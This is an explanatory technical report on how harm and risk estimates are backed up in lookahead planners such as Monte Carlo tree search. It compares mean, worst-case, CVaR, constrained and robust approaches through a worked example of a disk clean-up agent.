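# How risk estimates propagate through lookahead search in planning agents

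## What a lookahead planner computes and where risk enters

Lookahead search chooses an action by working out beforehand what could follow from each one. A planner starts from the present situation and lists the available actions and what each might lead to, then repeats this for some number of steps. It scores the situations where it stops, then works backwards through the tree of possibilities, combining scores until each action it could take now has a score. Chess and Go programs choose their moves this way, as do some planners for robots and aircraft collision avoidance.

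The backup is the rule for combining the scores. In chess, choosing the rule is fairly easy. A program designed to face a competent opponent takes the highest score at its own moves and the lowest at the opponent's. The choice is harder for harm to the outside world, because nobody is playing against the planner and most bad outcomes are unlikely. The average harm, the worst possible harm and the probability of a disaster are reasonable summaries of the same set of futures, but using one rather than another can lead the planner to choose a different action.

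### A server clean-up with three plans

Suppose a software agent manages a server whose disk is nearly full, and it has three plans for freeing space. Compress packs old files into archives, which frees a modest amount of space but always inconveniences the people who use those files. Prune deletes old logs, and one time in ten somebody needs them. Script runs a ready-made clean-up script, which frees the most space. But one time in ten the script follows a link out of the temporary directories into a folder that other teams share, and in one in ten of those cases it destroys their data.

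| Plan | Reward | What happens first | What happens next | Harm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress | 5 | Files become slower to open (certain) | – | 4 |
| Prune | 9 | Nobody needs the logs (0.9) | – | 0 |
| Prune | 9 | Somebody needs the logs (0.1) | – | 30 |
| Script | 10 | Script stays in temporary directories (0.9) | – | 0 |
| Script | 10 | Script reaches the shared folder (0.1) | Data survive (0.9) | 0 |
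| Script | 10 | Script reaches the shared folder (0.1) | Script destroys data (0.1) | 100 |

The reward measures freed space, and the agent receives it whatever else happens. The harm cost is a separate number for how bad the outcome is, with higher numbers being worse. The units are invented. A designer could merge the two columns by subtracting some multiple of the harm cost from the reward, but it is hard to foresee how the choice of multiple will affect the planner's caution. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) keeps reward and safety separate for this reason. The designer states an acceptable probability of failure, and the planner maximises reward within it.

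### States, actions and policies

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) defines it by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, the reward for that step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) uses a cost in place of the reward. The clean-up needs both a reward and a cost. Its discount factor can be 1 because its runs are short.

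A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The horizon is the number of steps over which outcomes count. The world model predicts what follows from an action without carrying it out, and it supplies the probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the action, and sometimes this dependence is what makes the problem hard. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a car that slows down near a crosswalk, making a pedestrian more likely to step out.

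"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is less restrictive than it sounds, since a designer can put anything relevant into the state. But it causes problems when the objective isn't a plain sum of costs. Santos and colleagues prove that for some such objectives, a policy that uses the whole history does strictly better than every policy that sees only the current state. For instance, a planner with a cap on total harm may have to include the harm so far in its state.

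Two kinds of value organise the calculation. V(s) is the value of being in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and following the policy afterwards. For harm costs, many planners use some version of

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · ρ[V(s′)],

where c is the immediate harm, γ is the discount factor, s′ ranges over the possible next states, and ρ is whatever rule turns a list of possible later values into one number. If ρ is the mean, this is the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s. Much of the work on risk-sensitive planning consists of putting something else in its place.

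Often the agent does not know which state it is in. The clean-up agent, for example, might be unable to tell whether a folder is shared. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) handles this by adding observations. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and updates it as observations come in. The planner can then treat the belief as the state and otherwise work as before. But averaging over a belief can hide danger. Pariente and Indelman (2026) point out in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* that planners normally use an action's average cost over the belief. If emptying a shared folder does harm of 100 and the folder is 95% likely to be private, the average cost is only 5. Averaged over only the worst 5% of the belief, it would be 100. They propose using this worst-case average and leaving the rest of the planner unchanged.

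### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

Six endings fit in a table, but real problems have too many to list. Three actions with ten possible outcomes each lead to 30⁵, or 24.3 million, endings after five steps. Go has around 200 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts around 250 moves. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, handles large trees by growing them one simulation at a time and running more simulations on the branches that look promising. *Learning to Play* says a typical search uses 1,000 to 10,000 simulations.

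The tree alternates between action nodes, where the agent chooses an action, and chance nodes, where the agent has already chosen and the world model assigns probabilities to what comes next. Script therefore has an action node in the middle, at the shared folder, even though the only option there is to let the script keep running.

Each simulation starts at the root with selection. The usual rule, UCT, gives every action a score of

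mean reward + C · √(ln N / n),

where N counts visits to the action node, n counts the visits that went to this action, and C is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for actions with few visits. Say the search has run twenty simulations of the clean-up, six of Compress, six of Prune and eight of Script, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and C equal to 1. The scores come to 1.207, 1.607 and 1.612. Script wins by a hair. Harm has played no part so far.

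At Script's chance node, the search draws an outcome from the world model. Suppose the first eight simulations all stayed in the temporary directories and the current one reaches the shared folder. That outcome has no node yet, so the search adds one, a step called expansion.

The leaf evaluator handles the next step, evaluation. In the original method, the search runs a playout, making random moves until the run ends and recording the result. Playouts can be slow, so Moss and colleagues train a neural network that directly estimates the value of a belief and, in a second output, the probability of failure. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models can evaluate leaves and also propose actions. In most of those trees, each action leads to a single next state, so there are no chance nodes.

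Suppose the playout ends with destroyed data, harm 100. The last step is backup. The search returns along its path to the root and updates every node it passed through. Script's visit count goes from 8 to 9, and its stored mean moves by the formula

new mean = old mean + (new result − old mean) / visits.

Mean harm jumps from 0 to 11.1. Mean reward stays at 10. The next simulation starts from the root with the new numbers.

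Wu (2026), in *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?*, argues that the four steps reduce to two operations, sampling a run and updating running averages, and that the tree is mostly a convenient place to store the results. On this view, the rules that pick actions inside the tree and during playouts are one policy, which has learned something inside the tree but nothing yet outside it. This affects harm estimates because the first score at a new leaf reflects what the playout policy would do from there. If that policy is random, the score reflects more reckless behavior than the agent will eventually show.

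### What the nodes store

An action node stores its visit count and a value. Each action has a chance node, which stores how often the search tried that action and the mean result. The two kinds of node can follow different update rules. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) describes a weighted average at chance nodes and a blend of average and maximum at action nodes. The general template in *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) has a separate backup function for each. So a designer can change how the planner treats random outcomes without changing how it treats its own choices.

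Some authors call the action node a "decision node" or "state node". *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) uses "action node" for the point just after the action, which is a chance node in this report's terms.

A running mean takes little memory but discards nearly all the information a cautious planner would use. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which one action always returns 5 and another returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. After enough simulations, both nodes store a mean of 5, and no later calculation can tell them apart. The paper's planners therefore store a full distribution of returns at each chance node, either as counts over a fixed grid of values or as weighted samples. A planner that needs only failure probabilities can store less, adding just a second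 running mean alongside the first.

When the simulations run out, the search must choose an action. *Learning to Play* recommends the action with the most visits over the one with the best mean, since a high mean may rest on a few lucky simulations. This is a sound precaution for ordinary rewards, but it needs to be reconsidered when actions can cause harm, because the search in the walk-through above allocated visits based on reward alone.

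### Three things people call risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk distinguishes several senses of the word, including an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its expected value. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A planner benefits from keeping probability and severity separate for as long as possible. For example, Prune fails more often than Script but less severely, and a backup loses that distinction when it combines probability and severity into one number.

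Uncertainty about the world model is a separate problem. The tree is the same whether the 0.1 probability of reaching the shared folder comes from one accident in ten trial runs or a thousand in ten thousand. Running more simulations does not reduce this uncertainty, because every simulation draws from the same world model and so cannot test whether the 0.1 is correct.

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, try to account for model error by adding a safety margin to the estimated harm at each node. The margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the visit count. This makes sense when visits bring in new data about the world, but when they only draw more samples from a fixed model, they reduce sampling error without reducing the model's error.

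### Four ways to summarise one list of outcomes

The table is based on ten equally likely runs of an action, with harms of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 and 40. Its last column shows what happens if the worst run does ten times as much harm.

| Measure | Definition | Value | Value if 40 becomes 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Each harm times its probability, summed | 5 | 41 |
| Worst case | Largest harm with any probability above zero | 40 | 400 |
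| Failure probability | Total probability of outcomes past a chosen line (here, harm of 5 or more) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | Average harm over the worst 20% of outcomes | 23 | 203 |

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the first two using a rescue robot in rubble. If the robot plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable route, and if it plans for the average, it may take a route that ends the mission. The worst case also ignores probability, so the 40 would count in full even if its probability were one in a million.

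Failure probability has the opposite limitation. Someone must set a threshold for failure, and all outcomes past it count the same, which is why the probability stays at 0.2 in the last column. As Akella and colleagues note, failure probability is itself the mean of a variable that is 1 when the failure happens and 0 otherwise. Execution risk is the probability that a run enters a failure state at some point before the horizon, and a chance constraint is an upper limit on that risk.

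CVaR (conditional value at risk), a measure from finance, is the average over the worst outcomes, where alpha sets the share of probability to include. The calculation starts at the worst outcome and works down, multiplying each outcome by its probability, until the included probability reaches alpha. If the last outcome would overshoot alpha, only part of its probability counts. The sum of these products is then divided by alpha. With alpha at 0.25, the calculation includes 0.1 probability for the 40, 0.1 for the 6, and the remaining 0.05 for the 2. The sum is 4 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 4.7, so CVaR is 4.7 / 0.25 = 18.8. With alpha at 1, CVaR is the mean, 5, and with alpha at 0.1 or below, it is the worst case, 40.

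Splitting the last outcome looks fussy, but it matters for short lists. Many papers also describe CVaR as the mean of everything at or above a cutoff, the value at risk, which here is 2. For smooth distributions the two descriptions agree. On this list the shortcut gives 16 instead of 18.8, and the clean-up plans have even fewer outcomes. A formula that is right in both cases is

CVaR = the minimum over w of { w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / alpha },

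where X is the harm, E is the mean and w is a trial cutoff. At w = 2 the mean excess over the cutoff is 4.2, and 2 + 4.2 / 0.25 is again 18.8.

The tail average can also be read as an allowance for error in the model's probabilities. Akella and colleagues state a theorem that CVaR, like a whole family of risk measures, equals the largest mean over some set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR, that set contains every reweighting of the outcomes that multiplies no probability by more than 1/alpha. At alpha 0.25, the probabilities of the 40 and the 6 can each rise from 0.1 to 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for the 2 and again gives a mean of 18.8. A planner that uses CVaR is therefore protected, up to that factor, against a world model that understates the probability of bad outcomes, but it is not protected against harms the model left out.

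When harm builds up over several steps, a planner can apply CVaR once to the total for the whole run (static CVaR) or separately at every chance node (nested CVaR). The two methods generally give different results.

### Costs, rewards and the meaning of alpha

From here on, harm is a cost, so higher is worse. Alpha is the tail fraction, so 1 gives the mean and values near 0 approach the worst case. Papers differ on these conventions, so the table shows what to enter to get the worst 10% of outcomes.

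| Source | Quantity | Symbol | Setting for the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akella and colleagues | Cost | beta | 0.1 |
| Pariente and Indelman (both papers) | Cost | alpha | 0.1 |
| Wongpiromsarn | Cost | alpha | 0.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cost | alpha | 0.9 |
| Trinh and colleagues | Reward | tau | 0.1, lower tail |

The mistake is easy to make and can change the result substantially. Entering 0.1 in Wongpiromsarn's formula, where alpha is a confidence level, gives an average over the worst 90% of outcomes. For the ten-run list, this is 5.6 instead of the intended 40. The parameter's name doesn't show which convention a paper uses, since Pariente and Indelman also say "confidence level" but mean the tail fraction. Usage can also be inconsistent within a paper. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that a smaller alpha is more conservative, but in discussing their first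 theorem they write that a larger one is more risk-averse. Their definition supports the second statement.

Sign conventions cause the same kind of trouble. The bad tail is the lower one for rewards and the upper one for costs. Trinh and colleagues convert between the two by negating every outcome, applying the lower-tail formula, and negating the result. Pariente and Indelman define CVaR correctly for costs but then describe its sample estimate as the mean of the smallest samples, when it should be the mean of the largest. Code that followed their description would rate the ten-run list as carrying no risk at alpha 0.2.

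## Backing up average harm

The simplest backup for harm is the running mean from the walk-through of MCTS. For each action a in state s, the search keeps Q_C(s, a), the mean harm from there to the end of the run. A planner that knows the probabilities can skip the sampling and compute this mean directly, with the Bellman equation applied to harm:

Q_C(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_C(s′),

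where P gives the world model's probabilities and V_C(s′) is the mean harm from s′ onwards.

Calculating mean harm step by step introduces no error. The mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, even when early and late harms depend on each other, and the mean over all runs equals the average of the group means, weighted by each group's probability. Each node therefore needs to pass only its mean harm up the tree. For Script, the shared-folder node has a mean harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the chance node before it has a mean harm of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. Calculating directly from the final outcomes gives the same answer, since data is destroyed with probability 0.01 and 0.01 × 100 = 1. The mean harm is 3 for Prune and 4 for Compress.

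*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of reward and harm equals the same weighted sum of their separate values. A planner can therefore back up reward and harm as two numbers and decide later how to weight them.

### Why a heavier penalty doesn't help

Planners usually weigh reward against harm by subtracting a penalty, so each plan's score is reward − λ × mean harm. The weight λ (lambda) is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of mean harm.

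| Plan | Reward | Mean harm | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | −35 |
| Prune | 9 | 3 | 9 | 6 | −21 |
| Script | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Script scores highest at every weight from zero upwards, because it has both the highest reward and the lowest mean harm. Its lead over Prune grows with the weight, from 1 point to 21. A designer who raises λ to protect the data therefore increases the lead of the only plan that can destroy them.

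The designer can get a different answer by changing the harm numbers. If each harm is squared, the means become 16 for Compress, 90 for Prune and 100 for Script, and the planner picks Compress once λ passes about 0.06. Squaring is a legitimate way to express a strong aversion to large losses, but it loses some of the convenience of averages. When harm builds up over several steps, the square of the total differs from the sum of each step's square, so the planner has to track accumulated harm in its state. The designer also has to choose among many possible curves, of which squaring is only one.

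### A limit on mean harm

Instead of choosing a price, a designer can set a limit d and ask for the highest mean reward among policies whose mean harm is at most d. This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. The standard way to solve one, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, is to turn the limit back into a price:

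minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over policies of { mean reward − λ · (mean harm − d) }.

Here λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and the algorithm finds it by trial. If the best policy at the current λ does too much harm, the price goes up, and if it does less than the limit allows, the price comes down:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (mean harm − d)).

Setting a limit on average harm spares the designer from guessing λ, but it doesn't address rare disasters because it constrains only the average. With a limit of 2 in the clean-up, Compress and Prune both exceed it, leaving only Script. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that a designer who cares about extreme outcomes can replace the mean in the constraint with a measure such as CVaR. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) likewise treats constrained and risk-aware planning as separate problems.

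A limit can also make it best to act at random. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the agent has a fourth option, leaving the disk alone, with no reward and no harm. Always choosing Script breaks the limit and always leaving the disk alone earns nothing, but a coin toss between them earns 5 on average with a mean harm of exactly 0.5. The corresponding penalty is 10 per unit of harm, at which both options score 0 and the planner is indifferent between them. The coin toss satisfies the limit only on average, so the other teams still face Script's full mean harm of 1 whenever it runs.

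### Adjusting the price during search

Lee and colleagues built this adjustment of λ into MCTS. Their planner, CC-POMCP, keeps a running mean of reward and another of harm for every action. It selects the action with the highest value of mean reward − λ × mean harm + the usual exploration bonus. After every simulation, it adjusts λ using the mean harm of the action that currently looks best at the root.

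The earlier walk-through shows how unstable this can be. Script's true mean harm is 1, well within the limit of 2, but its estimated mean after nine simulations was 11.1 because one of the nine had destroyed the data. With a step size of 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the update raises λ to 0.91. Script's score before the exploration bonus then falls from 10 to about −0.1, and the search favors other plans until λ comes back down.

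Lee and colleagues tested a baseline that forbids any action whose running mean exceeds the limit. It mostly behaved at random, because early estimates broke the limit for every action. In their version of the video game Pong, harm grew as the agent's paddle moved away from the centre. Under a limit of 50, CC-POMCP's average harm was 49.95 and it won by about 21 points to 3, while the baseline's average harm was 130. CC-POMCP scored worse under tighter limits. At a limit of 20, it lost by about 20 to 2 and still exceeded the limit, with an average harm of 25.4.

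CC-POMCP uses the same λ everywhere in the tree, which can keep it from finding the best plan. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the agent should be careful first and take risks afterwards. With a high λ the search stays on the careful branch throughout, and with a low λ it takes the reckless branch from the start, so no single λ produces the right sequence. The paper's method gives each node its own λ and adjusts it based on the harm still allowed from that node on.

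In a game where the agent can listen for a tiger or open one of two doors, the change reduced the share of runs that went over the limit from 59% to 27%, but average reward also fell, from −4.8 to −16.2. In a navigation task, the share fell from 10% to 2% with little loss of reward. The change brought no improvement in a carbon storage task where the limit was zero. This makes sense, because a single high penalty is enough when no harm is acceptable anywhere.

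The tiger result also shows that keeping mean harm under a limit does little to keep any one run under it. The original planner's mean harm was 0.66, below the limit of 0.9, but 59% of its runs exceeded 0.9.

### C-MCTS: learning the harm estimates in advance

Averages of simulated harm are noisy when harm is rare. For Script, harm in a single run has a standard deviation of about 10, so after 100 simulations the typical error in the mean is still about 1, as large as the mean. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of CC-POMCP's excess caution to this noise. It adds that the planner spends many simulations adjusting λ, and that its harm estimates come from a world model chosen for speed over accuracy.

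C-MCTS moves harm estimation to a training phase before deployment. During training, the planner acts in a slower, more accurate simulator with a range of λ values, so that the data include both cautious and reckless behaviour. C-MCTS uses the resulting data to train a safety critic, a group of neural networks that predict the mean harm following any action. Each network learns by adjusting its prediction towards the immediate harm plus its own prediction for the next step. This target is less noisy than the total harm from a whole run.

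The search does not use λ in deployment. Before adding an action to the tree, it sums the harm on the path so far and the critic's prediction of the harm on the rest of the path. If the total exceeds the limit, it leaves the action out. The other steps are ordinary MCTS, and the search backs up only reward.

The main test was Rocksample, in which a rover on a grid collects valuable rocks. Each use of its sensor counts as 1 toward a discounted total, which is limited to 1. The table compares average rewards.

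| Grid size and number of rocks | C-MCTS, 1,024 simulations | CC-POMCP, about 1 million simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 13.93 | 13.72 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 11.0 | 9.83 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 7.14 | 5.26 |

C-MCTS also exceeded the limit less often, but the thousandfold reduction doesn't include the training phase. Sensor use is also a mild harm that occurs in nearly every run, so Rocksample doesn't show how well a critic would learn about harm as rare as Script's, which occurs in one run in a hundred.

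A second test addressed model error more directly. In a small grid world, wind pushed the agent downwards with probability 0.3 in some squares. The planner's world model had no wind, while the training simulator had wind with probability 0.25. C-MCTS avoided the windy route and never entered an unsafe square. CC-POMCP, which took its harm estimates from the windless model, sometimes took that route and was blown into unsafe squares. So the critic can correct for errors in the planner's model, provided the training simulator is roughly right.

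A weak point of the design is that when the networks disagree by more than a set threshold, the planner ignores their prediction and keeps the action. With a threshold of 0.1, it ignored most predictions and exceeded the harm limit, but with a threshold of 0.5 it stayed within the limit. Unfamiliar actions therefore get through without a safety check, though they arguably need one most. Excluding them would be safer but might leave the planner with no actions to choose from.

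The limit is also poorly matched to where C-MCTS applies it. Suppose the limit in the clean-up example is 2. At the root, an accurate critic predicts a harm of 1 for Script, the probability-weighted average of 0 and 10, so C-MCTS allows it. At the shared folder, the critic predicts 10 for letting the script continue, so the same limit rules out the only available action, even though the average at the root already included that harm.

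### Threshold UCT: keeping the whole trade-off

A consistent planner must give each later node its own risk budget, which is the amount of harm still allowed from that node on. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný et al., 2024) shows that CC-POMCP sets these budgets incorrectly. In the paper's example, the limit on mean harm is 0.5, and an action leads with equal probability to a state where a harm of 1 is unavoidable or to a state where the agent can choose how much harm to risk. The first state alone contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the whole limit, so the agent should risk no harm in the second. CC-POMCP keeps a budget of 0.5 in both states, uses all of it in the second, and ends with a mean harm of 0.75.

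Threshold UCT replaces the single number at each node with a curve of achievable pairs of mean harm and mean reward. At a chance node, the backup averages the curves of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the immediate harm and reward. At an action node, it pools the curves of all the actions and discards every point for which another point, or a random mix of points, has lower mean harm and higher mean reward.

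In the clean-up with the do-nothing option, the pooled points, with harm listed first, are (0, 0) for leaving the disk alone, (1, 10) for Script, (3, 9) for Prune and (4, 5) for Compress. The backup discards Prune and Compress. Given a harm limit of 0.5, the planner mixes the nearest remaining points on either side of the limit so that the mean harm is exactly 0.5. This produces the same coin toss as before, between leaving the disk alone and Script, without waiting for λ to converge.

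If the coin selects Script, the budget becomes 1. After the outcome, it becomes 0 if the script stayed in the temporary directories and 10 if it reached the shared folder. Weighted by probability, these average to 1, which matches the budget before the outcome. If the script reached the shared folder, the agent now has a budget twenty times the original limit, and this is the correct reading of a limit on mean harm. Anyone who finds this alarming is objecting to the use of the mean, which a better search algorithm won't change.

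Kurečka and colleagues compared the planners on thousands of configurations, with 300 runs of each. In a simulation of Manhattan, the agent received a reward of 1 for every maintenance request it reached and a penalty of 0.1 if it arrived late. Threshold UCT kept its average harm within the limit in about 74% of configurations, and within a tolerance of 0.05 in all of them, using under 400 simulations per decision. CC-POMCP met the limit in about 94%, but it did so by refusing nearly every request, and its reward was as little as a tenth of Threshold UCT's. On small grid mazes with deadly traps, Threshold UCT earned more reward and also met the limit more often, in 78% of configurations against 59%.

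The curves take time to update. In one of the small mazes, Threshold UCT completed 324 simulations in the time CC-POMCP needed for 954. If any policy can meet the harm limit, Threshold UCT's mean harm is guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to that limit with enough simulations, but the 74% shows that a few hundred are not always enough.

### Harm from actions the agent would never take

So far the mean at an action node has stood for what the agent would do there. In plain MCTS it doesn't quite. The value of an action node is

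V(s) = Σ (N(s, a) / N(s)) · Q(s, a),

where N(s) counts the visits to the node and N(s, a) counts those that went to action a. This is an average over actions weighted by how often the search tried them, and the search tries bad actions on purpose to find out how bad they are. Suppose 20 of 100 visits went to an action with a 50% risk of failure and 80 to an action with none. The node reports a risk of 0.2 × 50% = 10%, although an agent that reached it would pick the safe action and run no risk. (The backup treats risks just like harm costs, since a failure probability is itself a mean.)

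Overstating harm can make the agent less safe. If the alternative is a branch where every action carries a 5% risk, the planner will choose that branch over the one estimated at 10%, even though the agent would not face that 10% risk. The bias penalises situations in which the agent still has a choice, including the choice to stop. Averaging can also understate harm. If 20 of 100 search visits go to a harmless action that the agent will reject for its low reward, and 80 go to an action with a 10% risk that it will take, the node's estimate is 8%.

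More search shrinks the problem, because UCT's visits to an inferior action grow only with the logarithm of the total number of visits. An action with 20 of the first 100 visits might have 40 of the first 10,000, and the reported risk would fall from 10% to 0.2%. But nodes deep in the tree never get 10,000 visits, and their early results stay in the averages above them. Which actions count as inferior also depends on the score that guides the search. If that score is reward alone, a risky but rewarding action will attract more visits over time.

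The obvious remedy is to back up only the best action's value. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, Klink and colleagues, 2019) explains that planners hesitate to do this for rewards because the maximum overstates what the agent can achieve, since the best-looking estimate is often just a lucky one, although the average understates it. Planners commonly average while simulations are few and move towards the maximum as they accumulate. *Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search* (2020) describes one such rule from Coulom's original work, which blends the average with the best action's value and gives that value more weight as visits to the action increase.

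Dam and colleagues propose a power mean as a compromise:

V(s) = ( Σ (N(s, a) / N(s)) · Q(s, a)^p )^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. Applying it to the example requires converting the risks to probabilities of success, 0.5 and 1. The node's reported risk is then 10% at p = 1, 7.8% at p = 2 and 2.2% at p = 10. Without the conversion, the formula moves towards the worst action as p grows, and the reported risk at p = 2 is 22%.

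The power mean also belongs only at action nodes, because the weights at a chance node represent probabilities that the agent cannot control. Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, use a running average for each action and a power mean across actions. They prove that, for any fixed p, the expected error at the root shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so halving the bound takes four times as many simulations.

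For harm, both the maximum and the power mean leave something out. They assume that the agent picks the action with the best value of whatever is being backed up, and an agent that picks actions for their reward, subject to a limit, does not pick the least harmful one. Its harm estimate should follow its actual choices:

V_C(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q_C(s, a),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take action a in state s. In the example this gives zero at once. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses the same form for reward at the root, weighting actions by the policy that the search recommends and leaving out any that it never tried. Threshold UCT gets a similar effect from its curves, which contain no visit counts, so a bad action drops out however often the search tried it.

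CC-POMCP lacks this protection, so the harm estimates it uses to adjust λ include exploratory moves deeper in the tree, which probably accounts for some of its caution. The policy-weighted form has its own weakness, because π only predicts the agent's later choices. The agent will run a new search before making each one, and if the new estimates lead it to choose differently, the harm estimate at the root will have been based on choices it didn't make.

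## Backing up the worst outcome

A planner can also leave probabilities out and ask how bad things could get. A chess program does this at its opponent's moves. For harm, the backup takes the most harmful outcome at each chance node and the least harmful action at each action node:

W(s, a) = c(s, a) + max over s′ of W(s′)

W(s) = min over a of W(s, a),

where s′ ranges over every next state with a probability above zero. For Script, the shared-folder node gets max(0, 100) = 100, and so does the chance node before it. Prune gets 30 and Compress gets 4. This reverses the order by mean harm. A limit of 20 leaves only Compress. A limit of 50 also admits Prune, which then wins on reward.

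Budgets are simpler here than under a limit on mean harm, where Threshold UCT had to give each branch its own budget. Here, the remaining budget is the limit minus the harm so far, regardless of how likely the branch was. An action is acceptable if its W does not exceed the remaining budget.

### Adversaries and absolute prohibitions

Suppose an attacker can write to the server's temporary directories. The 0.1 probability of reaching the shared folder came from past accidents, so it doesn't apply when someone plants a link on purpose. Taking the maximum is right at that node because the attacker chooses the outcome.

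The planner can take the maximum at some chance nodes and the average at others. If the attacker controls the link but not what happens to the data afterwards, the second chance node can keep its average of 10, and the first takes max(0, 10) = 10. Script still scores worse than Compress and Prune, but its score is 10 instead of 100.

The worst-case backup also suits a harm that must never occur, because it checks whether an action has any positive probability of leading to that harm. But the designer must actually require a probability of zero, and at least one available action must meet that requirement.

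### When every plan could end in disaster

Suppose a more detailed world model gives Compress and Prune each a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the shared data, with a harm of 100. All three plans now have a worst case of 100. With a limit of 20 on worst-case harm, the planner rejects all three, and without a limit they tie. If the planner breaks the tie by reward, it picks Script, which is 10,000 times as likely to destroy data as either alternative, so the more accurate model has made the agent less safe. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem if a full disk can also lose data.

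If a designer deletes outcomes below some probability, say 0.05, the answer depends on how finely the model divides events. Each of the two steps to Script's disaster has a probability of 0.1, so the cutoff keeps the disaster even though its overall probability is only 0.01. But if the model splits the first step into ten kinds of link, each with a probability of 0.01, the cutoff removes them all, and the disaster with them.

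### A worst case that rises with search effort

MCTS can also miss the worst outcome, because it can only take the maximum over outcomes it has sampled. Each simulation of Script has a 1% chance of destroying data, so n simulations all miss that outcome with probability 0.99ⁿ.

| Simulations of Script | Chance of missing the disaster | Average reported worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 39 |
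| 100 | 37% | 63 |
| 300 | 5% | 95 |

Unlike a sample mean, which is right on average at any sample size, a sample maximum can only be too low or exactly right, and it rises as the search continues. This makes comparisons between actions unreliable. After 50 simulations of each plan, somebody has almost certainly needed the deleted logs in at least one simulation of Prune, but Script has probably not destroyed anything in any of its simulations. The most likely maximums are therefore 4 for Compress, 30 for Prune and 0 for Script. With a limit of 20, the planner chooses Script about six times in ten.

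Using harm estimates to guide the search can make this worse. Once a simulation finds a disaster, the search moves to other actions, and the ones it has examined least look safest. In a small tree, the planner can list every outcome in the world model instead of sampling, but it will still miss outcomes the model lacks, such as those a language model never generates.

### The worst model instead of the worst outcome

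A less extreme approach keeps the averages but allows for error in the probabilities behind them. The designer specifies a set of plausible world models, and the planner uses whichever gives the highest mean harm. This is called a robust Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats it as a kind of two-player game in which the opponent chooses the probabilities and leaves the outcome to chance.

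Garud Iyengar, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, set out the standard version in 2005. As *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes it, each pair of state and action has its own set of possible probabilities, unrelated to the sets elsewhere. For harm, the backup is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′),

where U(s, a) is the set of plausible distributions over next states. A common choice is every distribution that differs from the model's by at most r in total variation distance, meaning that at most r of the probability has moved from some outcomes to others. The table applies this to the clean-up, moving probability only between outcomes that each plan already lists.

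| r | Compress | Prune | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 30 | 100 |

The top row is the average backup and the bottom row is the worst-outcome backup. In between, r represents how wrong the model's probabilities might be, which a designer can estimate. It should be larger when a probability is based on fewer trial runs.

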